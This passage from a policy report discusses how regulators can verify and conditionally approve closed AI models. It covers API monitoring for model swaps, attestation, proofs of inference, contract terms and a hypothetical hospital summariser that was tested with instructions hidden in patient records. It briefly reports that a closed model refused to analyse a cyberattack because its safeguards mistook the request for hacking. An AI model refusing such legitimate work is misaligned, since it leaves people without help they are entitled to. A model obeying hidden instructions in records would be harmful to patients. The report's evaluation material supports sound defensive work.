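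If a supplier buys access through a reseller, the provider's official service can act as the reference. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) used model equality testing to compare three resellers with the official service, and one sold a "GPT-5" whose answers differed measurably from the official model's. The paper warns that passing the test doesn't prove a reseller is serving the official model, because the test covers only the sampled questions.

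#### Cheap daily checks

Some services return token probabilities, which makes monitoring much cheaper. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a method of sending the letter "x", asking for one token in reply, and comparing the average probabilities with earlier ones. At GPT-4.1's prices, checking every hour costs about $0.14 a year. In experiments, the method could detect a single step of extra training.

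The team used it to monitor 189 services for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, almost all in open-weight models hosted by third parties and none in OpenAI's 19 services. Nobody outside the companies knows how many of the 37 were real. When the researchers asked about some of them, xAI and Fireworks AI didn't reply, while Lambda and Nebius AI declined to give details. A regulator that can demand documents would have learned more.

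Chauvin and colleagues (2026) detect changes in services that return only text by using prompts for which the model rates two first words as almost equally likely. At the lowest temperature setting, a model normally gives the same first word every time, but when two words are nearly tied, tiny differences in the calculation can produce either one. Even a small change to the model's weights tends to break the tie. They checked 53 services daily for 23 days and found lasting changes in eight. One change matched Together AI's public changelog, which showed that the company had redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different one with 14 billion.

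Hourly checks of this kind would cost an average of $0.52 per service a year, though the researchers chose mainly cheap services. The method failed on two services that hid the model's reasoning, because the researchers couldn't see the first word of that reasoning. Many closed models also come with their reasoning hidden, so the ministry should test during the assessment whether the method works on the hospital's model.

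#### Sample size and false alarms

Suppose that during the assessment the hospital model answered one such prompt "yes" and "no" equally often. The ministry now repeats the prompt *n* times a day and raises an alarm if either word appears at least *c* times. If nothing has changed, the chance of a false alarm on a given day is

2 × [C(*n*, *c*) + C(*n*, *c* + 1) + … + C(*n*, *n*)] / 2<sup>*n*</sup>

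where C(*n*, *c*) is the number of ways to choose *c* answers out of *n*. The last column of the table assumes that an update has made one of the words appear 90% of the time.

| Answers per day | Alarm threshold | False alarms per year | Chance of noticing the update on a given day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 23 | 59% |
| 20 | 16 | 4.3 | 96% |
| 20 | 18 | 0.15 | 68% |
| 40 | 31 | 0.25 | 99.5% |

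With 20 answers, raising the threshold from 16 to 18 cuts false alarms from about four a year to one in seven years, but the ministry then misses the update on almost a third of days. With 40 answers, it can have few false alarms and still notice nearly every such change. Even with 20, the stricter threshold is often good enough, because the ministry can still catch a lasting change on a later day. The chance of missing the update three days in a row is only about 3%. A regulator that monitors 50 services has more reason to be strict, since the looser threshold would give it more than 200 false alarms a year.

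#### Partial swaps and evasion

These tests are weaker if the provider changes the model for only some requests. *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, presents a test that looks for individual answers the advertised model would have been unlikely to produce. The test first adjusts for legitimate differences in settings, which tend to affect all the answers together. On 26 services that had not swapped the model, its false-alarm rate was at most 6.9%. When 10% of answers were replaced, it detected the swap with 200 requests at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 combinations of model and request type. In one of the other three, it never detected the swap, even with 400 requests. Adapted versions of two older tests, including model equality testing, detected no 10% swaps with 200 requests.

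The auditor needs the advertised model's weights to score the answers, so the ministry couldn't use this method on GPT-5.5 without help. Either OpenAI, under supervision, or an authority with access to the weights would have to do the scoring.

A dishonest provider could also recognise the monitoring questions and send them to the old model. A one-letter prompt is easy to spot, so the ministry should mix in ordinary hospital questions and send some of them through the hospital's account. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) concludes that no software-based method available to users works reliably against a determined provider. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) gives one reason, that similar models often behave alike, and proposes examining the reasoning summaries that some services show.

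### Checks that need the provider's help

The provider can supply stronger evidence, but *IMMACULATE* (2026) sets out two conditions that make this difficult. The check should place little burden on an honest provider, and it should keep the model's weights and internal workings secret.

During the assessment, the provider can give the assessor a hash of the model's weights, the same kind of code it could deposit for its training data. An inspector can later compute the hash again and compare the two. Even if they match, the provider may be using another file to answer customers. The system instructions and filters need their own hashes. A mismatch is also hard to interpret, because even converting the weights to another file format changes the hash.

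Attestation lets a regulator check the hash of the model loaded on a running machine. Some processors have a protected area and a secret signing key, both built in by the manufacturer. When the provider loads the model, the processor computes hashes of the weights and software. The regulator sends the processor a random number, and the processor signs the number and the hashes and returns them. The signature shows that the reply is recent and comes from a genuine chip. The regulator then compares the hashes with those from the assessment.

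*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* considers secure hardware the most robust defence against model swaps made in software. The regulator still has to trust the chip's maker, and each attestation covers only the machine that sent it. A provider could attest one machine and send most patients' questions to others, unless the hospital's software requires a valid attestation before every connection. Someone also has to know what the hashed program does, so the paper calls for open-source software and a way to verify the hashes.

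#### Proofs of model outputs

A cryptographic proof doesn't require trust in a chip. The provider publishes a commitment, a code that fixes the weights in advance. It can then send an answer with a proof that the committed weights produced it from the user's request. If the proof reveals nothing else about the weights, it is a zero-knowledge proof.

These proofs used to be far too slow for large models. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured 388 seconds for an earlier system, zkLLM, on a model with 7 billion parameters. The paper's own method takes milliseconds because it checks only a path through the network, but each proof discloses the weights along that path. *NanoZK* (2026) proves one layer at a time and produces proofs of only a few kilobytes, but its published timings are for much smaller models.

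Two systems from 2026 can handle larger models. In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) proved 4,096 tokens on a 32-billion-parameter model using one graphics processor, at a cost of 6.4 cents. Solberg also describes FlashProve, Anthropic's system for a model with about 400 billion parameters that uses 16 billion of them for each token.

| System | Parameters | Time to prove | Size of proof | Hides the weights |
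|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 7 billion | 388 seconds for one answer | 183 kB | Yes |
| Sable | 32 billion | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | 134.8 MiB | No |
| FlashProve | 400.7 billion | About 9 seconds per 1,024 tokens, averaged over a batch | 18.8 MB | Yes |

All three measurements used open-weight models, so the figures for a leading closed model may be quite different. Sable doesn't suit closed models anyway, because Solberg estimates that secret weights would leak after about 20,000 proofs. FlashProve avoids this, but under its default policy each proof checks only one token, whereas a Sable proof covers the whole reply, including the model's random choices and where it stopped.

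*FlashProve-Next* (2026) adapts the approach to commercial services. The provider commits to the weights when it publishes the model, and later proofs do not reveal them. The system needs about 32 bytes of extra storage per parameter, or 22 terabytes for a model with 700 billion parameters, which a large provider can easily supply.

The proofs also constrain how the provider runs the model. Ordinary systems can give slightly different results on different machines, so Sable converts the model to exact whole-number arithmetic. On a standard text, the converted model's most likely next token matched the original's at only 86.3% of positions. A regulator that wants such proofs should therefore assess the converted version and check that customers get it.

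At Sable's price, proving every request would cost $64,000 a day for a service that handles a million requests of this length daily. The regulator can instead ask for proofs of a random sample of past requests. If the provider had used another model for 1% of requests, a sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them, and the proofs would cost about $19. The hospital has to keep the original answers, or the provider could run the right model afterwards and prove a different answer. A valid proof shows only which weights produced the text, not that the model is safe or that a filter outside the proof worked properly.

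### The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre

UK experts had a similar problem with telecoms equipment, even though they could read the vendor's source code. Their centre opened in Banbury in November 2010 to examine the Chinese company Huawei's products for British networks. Huawei owned the centre, but its staff needed high-level UK security clearance, and a board chaired by the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) oversaw its work. It had 39 staff at the end of 2020, according to the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021* (2021).

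Network equipment runs a binary, a file built from source code. To confirm that they had read the right code, the experts tried to build the binary themselves and compare it with the one Huawei released, a check they called binary equivalence.

In 2018, the Oversight Board of the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) reported that Huawei's build process was not repeatable. Huawei had also sent the centre only part of the code from its archives, and when it resent the packages, every one contained more code. Huawei and the centre tried to fix the process for four products, but after considerable effort they had a repeatable build for only one.

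A year later, no UK operator had been able to install that version, because it depended on other software versions that their networks didn't have. The centre found that some of Huawei's build tools could produce different results from the same code, and that its build machines contained leftovers from earlier work. The HCSEC Oversight Board's 2019 report said no one could be confident that the code the experts had examined was the code running in UK networks. Britain had first demanded proper version control from Huawei in 2010.

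In its next report, the HCSEC Oversight Board (2020) said that the centre had verified eight builds. But each match was still a special project, and the NCSC doubted that Huawei could keep doing this. The four UK operators were also using five versions of the same 5G base station, so the experts had to repeat much of their analysis. Huawei promised matching builds for all official versions of its network products sold in the UK from December 2020.

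A match between code and binary does not show whether the code is good. In 2018, the centre reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues to UK operators. The NCSC attributed the defects to poor engineering and did not believe they came from Chinese state interference.

An AI regulator would find a model's weights easier to check than Huawei's software, because the regulator can compare hashes without rebuilding anything. The programs that run the model and filter its answers could cause the same trouble as Huawei's code, especially if each region has its own version. The regulator would also have less access than the British experts did, because a hospital holds no copy of a closed model, while telecoms operators kept Huawei's equipment in their own networks. The experience with Huawei suggests asking for repeatable builds and version records before the first approval, while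 the provider still has a strong reason to supply them.

### Change notices and reassessment

Outside monitoring works best alongside notices from the provider, which the ministry can require through the supplier's contract. A useful notice lists the part that changed, the old and new versions, the customers affected, the date and the provider's own test results. Nebius AI told Chauvin and colleagues that it changes its services regularly, so a small ministry could soon receive more notices than it can read. The ministry should decide in advance which changes require new tests.

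| Event | Response |
|---|---|
| New weights or further training | Repeat the main tests before hospitals use the new version |
| Quantization, new processors or new software for running the model | Repeat a fixed sample of tests, and the full set if the scores fall |
| New system instructions or filters | Repeat the tests of refusals and safeguards |
| New tools or permissions for an agent | Test what the agent can do with them |
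| Monitoring alarm without a notice | Repeat the check, then ask the provider to explain within a few days |
| Serious incident | Test the affected use again, and suspend it if patients may be at risk |

The ministry should compare each new version with both the previous version and the one it originally assessed. Otherwise, ten updates that each raised the rate of dangerous answers by 10% could together multiply it by 2.6 without any single change looking important. Urgent repairs should be exempt from advance notice. If somebody finds a way to make the chatbot recommend fatal doses, the provider should change the filter at once and send the notice afterwards.

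Incident reports should cover faults that the provider has already repaired, because doctors may have acted on the wrong answers. Reports under the AI Act go to the AI Office, so a hospital needs its own arrangement for receiving them. The provider should state when the fault began and ended, which versions it affected and, if possible, which requests. If a fault affected 16% of a hospital's 5,000 daily requests for two weeks, a list of the affected requests would reduce the number of answers doctors had to review from 70,000 to 11,200.

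## Choosing between approval, conditions and refusal

A regulator that has read the documents, run the tests and set up monitoring will still have doubts about a closed foreign model, and hospitals will want an answer. Besides approving or refusing the model outright, the regulator can approve it for one use but not another, set an end date for the approval, or accept a gap in the evidence if a contract limits the damage.

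| Decision | Evidence that justifies it | Who has to prove what |
|---|---|---|
| General approval | Good evidence on all five claims for every likely use | The provider, for every use |
| Approval for named uses | Tests of those uses in the local language, with the settings in service | The supplier, for those uses only |
| Approval that expires | Evidence that is good now but will age | The supplier, again at each renewal |
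| Approval with contract terms | Remaining doubts that the buyer can monitor or limit | The supplier, through records it has to keep producing |
| Certificate for a product | Tests of the finished product, including its own checks on the model | The product's maker |
| Suspension | A serious incident or an unexplained change | The regulator, to impose it; the provider, to have it lifted |
| Refusal | A failed test, or no evidence on a claim that the use depends on | The supplier, if the government is buying; the regulator, if it wants to ban sales |

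A government cannot justify general approval of a model like GPT-5.5, because nobody can test everything that people might ask of it. It also needs a specific reason to refuse a model, and a provider's secrecy about its weights is a poor reason to reject a tool that tidies up meeting notes.

A ministry buying software can put the whole burden of proof on the supplier and decline to buy if the answers are poor, but a regulator that wants to stop a company from selling usually has to justify this to a court. Under the AI Act, a provider can put a general-purpose model on the market without anyone's approval, so the Commission has to make a case before removing one, though it can order interim measures in urgent cases. Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models* (2026) proposes that the US instead require every model, foreign or domestic, to pass tests for cyber, biological and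 loss-of-control risks before sale. The government could withdraw a model if later tests revealed a flaw.

An end date also shifts the burden of proof to the supplier, who has to submit fresh evidence to renew an approval that expires after a year. To revoke a permanent approval, a regulator has to prove that something has gone wrong.

How much evidence a regulator needs depends on how quickly it can undo a mistake. Let *q* be the chance that the model has a serious fault that the tests missed, *h* the number of patients the fault would harm each day, and *t* the days until somebody notices and stops it. The expected harm is

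*q* × *h* × *t*

With *q* = 10%, *h* = 2 and *t* = 200, that comes to 40 patients. If the ministry starts with a tenth of the hospitals and good logs cut the delay to 20 days, the figure falls to 0.4 without any further testing. But a small start and good logs limit only harm that stops when the service stops. Hospitals can't take back leaked patient records, so the ministry needs the evidence on security before approval.

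### Contract terms

A ministry may have no legal right to see a foreign provider's records, but it can refuse to sign a contract that doesn't include audit rights. These allow the ministry, or an expert it appoints, to inspect records and question staff. Often the ministry's contract is with a local supplier, which has no right to inspect the provider either. The supplier's contract with the provider must then contain the same audit rights, and the ministry should read that contract before signing its own. The ministry should also use these rights once before launch, on something small such as last month's filter changes. If the provider sends only marketing material, the ministry still has time to look elsewhere.

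Hospitals should keep their own logs, because the provider may delete its copies or withhold them in a dispute. Each entry should include the record sent, the answer returned, the version label, the time and any correction by the doctor. When the provider reports a fault weeks later, staff can use the logs to find the patients it affected. The logs also duplicate very private data, so the contract has to specify who may read them and when the hospital deletes them.

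The ministry needs advance notice of changes, say 60 days, so that it has time to retest the model. It also needs the right to stay on the old version during that period.

The exit plan sets out what hospitals will do if the service stops. A notice clause could not have kept Anthropic's models running through the US suspension of June 2026. Hospitals need a fallback they can use the same morning, either another model that has passed the same tests or doctors who can still work from the original records. They could test the plan with a one-day drill each quarter.

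Governments can make up for some missing evidence by holding companies liable for a model's failures. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* reports that the Trump administration had considered letting US companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches. A company that must pay for failures will examine a model more carefully. But a supplier with only €2 million can't compensate a million patients for a data leak, so the contract should also require insurance.

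Several countries that buy together have a better chance of changing a large provider's standard terms than a single ministry does.

### A health ministry's decision

In this invented case, the health ministry in a non-EU country of 12 million people is considering software that summarises patient records for hospital doctors. A domestic supplier built it on a closed US model. If every hospital used the software, it would produce about 20,000 summaries a day and save a doctor perhaps five minutes on each.

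The ministry mainly worries that a summary will leave out a critical fact, such as an allergy or a blood thinner. It took 1,200 old records, removed the names, and had both the software and doctors summarise them. Two other doctors graded the summaries without knowing whether the software or a doctor had written each one. A critical fact was missing from 18 of the software's summaries (1.5%) and 36 of the doctors' (3%). The software's true omission rate on such records could be anywhere from about 0.9% to 2.4%.

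The testers also hid instructions in 600 records. One referral letter, for example, included an instruction to leave out a diagnosis. The model followed none of them, which puts the upper bound on the success rate of such attacks at about 0.5%. It refused to summarise 9 of 300 records that described suicide attempts or abuse, presumably because the subject triggered a filter.

| Claim | Evidence obtained | Remaining doubt | Condition |
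|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 18 critical omissions in 1,200 summaries, against 36 by doctors | The records came from large hospitals; rural ones may be messier | Start in six hospitals of different kinds; show allergies and current medicines, copied directly from the record, beside each summary |
| Behaviour | No hidden instruction worked in 600 attempts; 9 refusals in 300 sensitive records | A determined attacker could tailor an attack to this model | The software can't send messages or change records; staff summarise what it refuses |
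| Training data | The provider's public summary; no answer on whether it used patients' forums | Whether the provider had a right to the data | No training on hospital records; the provider pays for a replacement if a court stops the model |
| Security | A recent outside audit, which officials read in full at the provider's office | Access by the provider's staff; orders from foreign courts | The supplier removes names and identity numbers before sending; the provider deletes each record once it has answered |
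| Identity | A dated version that the provider will keep for a year; stored answers for comparison | The provider could send a small share of requests to another model | Daily checks, 60 days' notice of changes, and suspension after an alarm that nobody can explain |

Even with the conditions, a record without a name may identify a village's only patient with a rare disease. The ministry also can't verify that the provider deletes anything, so it relies on the audit and the threat of ending the contract.

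The ministry treats the training-data claim differently from the rest. Because the test records had never been public, it can trust the score without knowing what the provider collected. It leaves the courts to decide whether the collection was lawful, and states in its decision that it has not approved the data. A copyright or data protection authority couldn't set that question aside, since it would be the authority's main concern.

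The ministry approves the software for one year, in six hospitals, for summaries that a doctor reads before treating a patient. Hospitals may not use it to decide who is seen first, to prescribe, or to advise patients. The six hospitals will produce about 2,000 summaries a day, of which about 30 will lack a critical fact, compared with 60 if doctors wrote them all. The list of allergies and medicines should reveal many of these omissions. The software will also save doctors about 167 hours a day. Doctors may come to trust the summaries and stop opening the records, so the ministry will test the doctors every few months on practice cases with planted errors.

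If the provider offered the same model with the same test results but wouldn't keep a fixed version and reserved the right to update it at any time, the ministry should refuse. Its 1,200 graded summaries would describe a model that might be replaced within a month. Grading a new set at ten minutes a summary would take two doctors about five weeks of full-time work each, so with monthly updates, a new version would always arrive before they finished.

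### Certifying a product built on somebody else's model

The ministry learned much less about the model than about the product it approved. A product certificate covers one purpose and one combination of model version, system instructions, filters and the maker's own checks. The regulator can inspect a domestic maker, and the maker can add protections that don't depend on the model, such as the list of allergies copied from the record. But the certificate doesn't carry over to another product with the same model. A bad update could affect every product built on that model at once, so the regulator should keep a register of the model version each product uses.

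EU law treats an EU firm that builds a high-risk product on a US model as the provider of that product, so the firm has to prove that it complies even though it cannot see the model's weights or training data. Whether a tool that summarises medical records counts as high-risk depends largely on its purpose. It is probably a medical device that needs an outside assessment if it informs treatment, but it may not be if it only shortens records for the archive.

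European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, has postponed the high-risk rules. The dates now in force are:

- 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the AI Act, such as recruitment
- 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products listed in Annex I, such as medical devices
- 2 August 2030 for high-risk systems intended for public authorities that were on the market before those rules applied

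Other systems already on the market when the rules begin to apply are exempt until their design changes significantly. Products built on closed models could therefore lose their exemption because of a change their developers didn't make, as the firm in Lyon might if the US provider replaces the model in 2029. The postponement doesn't affect the duties of general-purpose model providers.

The Omnibus also strengthened the firm's position with its model supplier. Under the amended Article 25(4), the two must agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help that the firm needs "to fully comply". A breach can now bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. Suppliers of free tools and components are exempt from this duty, but suppliers of general-purpose models are not, even if they use an open-source licence.

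This is a real gain, but it has several gaps. Article 25 is one of the postponed rules, so makers of medical devices can't rely on it until August 2028. Until then, they have only the information that providers already owe to firms that build on their models. The help required depends on the "generally acknowledged state of the art", and the provider and the device maker may disagree about what that includes. A provider that dislikes the terms can also stop selling to makers of medical devices.

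Article 25(2) applies when a firm turns another provider's AI system into a high-risk one, for example by making a general assistant into a diagnostic tool. The original provider must then supply documentation, describe known failures and give targeted access for testing, unless it has clearly specified that customers may not turn its system into a high-risk one. Cautious providers will surely include that restriction.

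Training data is the hardest part of the firm's file. The Act requires developers of high-risk systems to use training data that meet quality criteria, and the firm can't examine data that the provider keeps secret. For systems developed without training a model, the criteria apply only to the test data. The firm could argue that this exception covers it because it trained nothing itself, but an assessor could reply that the system contains a trained model, whoever trained it. The firm's best protection is a thorough test of the finished product on local patients' records and a plain list of what the provider refused to disclose.

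The bodies that assess medical devices won't have seen the model's training data or parameters either. They may assess AI in these devices for now, but must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. The Omnibus has a separate designation code for products based on general-purpose models, so the firm should at least get an assessor who knows the subject. After the assessment, a national authority supervises the firm's product, while the AI Office supervises the model and, with some exceptions, products made by the model's developer. The national authority may therefore find a fault that only the AI Office can trace to its cause.

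### Italy's order against DeepSeek

In January 2025, Italy acted against DeepSeek largely because of its makers' answers to a regulator. On 28 January, the national data protection authority asked the two Chinese companies that run DeepSeek what personal data they collected, whether they stored it in China, and what they had used to train the model. It gave them 20 days to answer (Garante Privacy, 2025).

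According to Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025), the companies replied the next day that they hadn't entered the Italian market and didn't plan to, that they had removed the app from Italian app stores, and that EU data protection law didn't apply to them. Officials found that the app was gone from the stores, but the website still worked and registered users could still log in.

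Garante Privacy (2025) called the reply "entirely unsatisfactory" and on 30 January ordered the companies to immediately stop processing the data of people in Italy. It found that they failed to explain their use of personal data, offered a privacy policy only in English, stored data in China without the required safeguards, and had not appointed a representative in the EU. It also opened an investigation.

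The authority was able to act within two days, without testing the model, because the companies had to explain themselves and refusing to do so was itself a breach. But the order didn't establish whether DeepSeek's answers were accurate or what the companies had trained it on. It was also hard to enforce against a website in China. In June 2025, Italy's competition authority opened a case over DeepSeek's failure to warn users about false answers, which suggests that Italians could still reach the service.

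In that second case, DeepSeek cooperated. Reuters' *Italy closes probe into DeepSeek after commitments to warn of AI 'hallucination'* (2026) reported that the authority had closed the case in return for binding commitments. GALA, an alliance of advertising lawyers, dates the decision to 16 December 2025 and notes that DeepSeek had previously shown only a generic notice that users were dealing with AI. According to AGCM's *The Italian Competition Authority secures transparent information on “hallucination” risks* (2026), DeepSeek put a permanent warning in Italian below the chat window, gave clearer information before registration, and promised to invest in reducing false answers. The authority found no infringement, and closed similar cases against France's Mistral and the Turkish operator of NOVA AI. The Next Web's *Italy’s antitrust authority closes probes into DeepSeek, Mistral, and Nova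 AI* reported that the companies had 120 days to comply before they risked fines.

The competition authority got more cooperation partly because it asked for less. Adding a warning label takes a company almost no effort, while an honest answer about training data could expose it to lawsuits. The label may lead some users to check the model's answers, but it doesn't make the model more accurate. For the systems it supervises, the AI Office can now also make a company's commitments binding, and it can reopen the case if the company breaks them or gave incomplete information. The power to reopen a case over incomplete information is valuable when the company holds most of the evidence.

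A company subject to the same privacy rules may receive a lighter penalty if it at least appoints an EU representative. In July 2026, the privacy authority fined the US firm behind the chatbot service Character.AI €158,000, partly because it had appointed its representative late, the Italian news agency Radiocor reported. The firm also had shortcomings in protecting children.

### China's registration of AI services

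China asks for proof of compliance before launch. A provider must file its algorithm with the national internet regulator and its AI service with the provincial one, according to Yin, Deng and colleagues in *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026). This requirement covers generative AI services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026). Just Security reports that the developer, foreign or domestic, must also show that the model passes China's strict content controls.

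An application that only calls a registered model through an API can take the easier route of registering with the local regulator. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) reports that 748 services had completed the national filing and 435 applications had registered by the end of 2025. Another 48 services and 46 applications followed in January and February 2026. China thus applies the stricter check to the service that offers the model, whereas the health ministry applied it to the finished product.

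Apple Intelligence, Apple's set of AI features, reached US customers in October 2024. Chinese regulators didn't register it for phones until July 2026, under the name of an Apple company in Shanghai. China Daily's *Apple Intelligence approved for China, Cook says in Shanghai* (2026) reported that the first features would include translation and writing tools, but not the AI version of Siri. Tablets and laptops were registered separately in November, according to EconoTimes' *Apple Intelligence Gains China Registration for Tablets and Laptops* (2026).

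Chinese customers also get a different model. 凤凰网's *Apple智能新增平板和笔记本场景备案，国行覆盖范围扩大* (2026) cites a Reuters report that Apple trained a model for the Chinese market with support from Alibaba, whose Qwen models are part of the service. China's rules haven't kept Apple out, but it needed a local subsidiary, a local partner and a model made for the country.

For a regulator, this solves the problem of a distant provider more thoroughly than the EU's representative does, because the responsible company is in Shanghai. But a check on political content does not reveal errors in a hospital's summaries. Enforcement also takes a lot of work. 植德律师事务所's *人工智能月刊* (2026), a Chinese law firm's digest, reports that the first stage of a 2026 campaign dealt with more than 14,000 non-compliant AI products. That is about eleven times the number of services and applications on the register in February, though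 many of the products may have broken other rules.

Few governments could copy the Chinese system, because most markets are too small to justify a separate model. Apple had good reason to train one for a market of 1.4 billion people, but would be very unlikely to do so for a market of 12 million.

### Refusing too much and promising too much

If the health ministry refuses the software, hospitals lose the nearly 1,700 hours of doctors' time a day that a full launch would save. Based on the test results, patients would also get about 600 summaries a day with a critical omission, instead of 300 with the software. The ministry should count these losses even though nobody will publicize them.

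Some doctors will get around the ban by pasting records into personal chatbot accounts on their phones. If they did this for 5% of summaries, 1,000 records a day would leave the hospitals, probably with patients' names still in them and without logs or a contract. The ministry can roughly estimate the number from anonymous surveys and network records. A refusal works better if hospitals offer an approved tool the same day.

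Refusing a single purchase carries less risk of retaliation than a ban, because several US trade agreements exempt procurement. Just Security warns that governments may use safety as a "smokescreen for protectionism", and a foreign provider will look for signs of it. The ministry can defend its decision more easily if it applies the same tests to domestic products and publishes the results.

A certificate that overstates a model's safety does harm that is harder to notice. For example, doctors who see the label "safe for clinical use" might check the model's summaries less often and catch 30% of omissions instead of 80%. With 300 faulty summaries a day, they would miss 210 instead of 60, even though the model hasn't changed. Officials who signed the certificate may also be slow to admit that it was wrong.

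The ministry can avoid much of this by putting the test result on the certificate. It would say that the software missed a critical fact in 18 of 1,200 summaries, and that doctors should therefore check allergies and medicines against the record. When the evidence is mixed, a narrow approval with an accurate label usually does less harm than either a broad certificate or a ban, provided that the ministry has the staff to enforce its conditions. Without that staff, a narrow approval is in effect a general one, and the ministry should consider refusing.

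### Downloadable models as a substitute

A ministry that can't get acceptable terms from a closed provider can run a model with downloadable weights on its own servers. The version then stays fixed until the ministry changes it, patient records don't have to leave the hospital network, and no foreign company can close the account. Hugging Face used this option after OpenAI's models attacked it. According to Just Security, a closed US model refused to analyse the intrusion because its safeguards classified the request as attempted hacking. Hugging Face then did the analysis with China's GLM-5.2 on its own machines.

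In the invented case, the ministry also tried an open-weight model on the 1,200 records. The model missed a critical fact in 30 of them, compared with 18 for the closed model and 36 for the doctors. Chance could explain the gap between the two models, and the open model did no worse than the doctors. If the closed provider refused to keep a fixed version, the ministry could reasonably choose the open model instead. Otherwise, it could keep the open model ready as part of the exit plan.

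To run Kimi K3 as the substitute, the ministry would need expensive servers and people to operate them, because the model's 2.8 trillion parameters alone would fill 2.8 terabytes of memory at one byte each. A smaller model may be good enough for summaries. Unless the ministry pays a company for support, nobody is obliged to fix the model when researchers find a new way to hijack it.

MacCarthy (2026) acknowledges in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* that users can remove the safeguards from open-weight models, sometimes within minutes. He still wants governments to test these models and ban those that fail, and argues that a ban could be enforced against the platforms and cloud companies that most people rely on to get them. It wouldn't stop people from using copies they had already downloaded. Removable safeguards matter less when a ministry runs the model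 for hospitals on its own servers, because the ministry decides who can change it. The ministry still has to protect those servers against its own staff as well as outsiders, and check after every repair that the hospitals are still running the version it tested.
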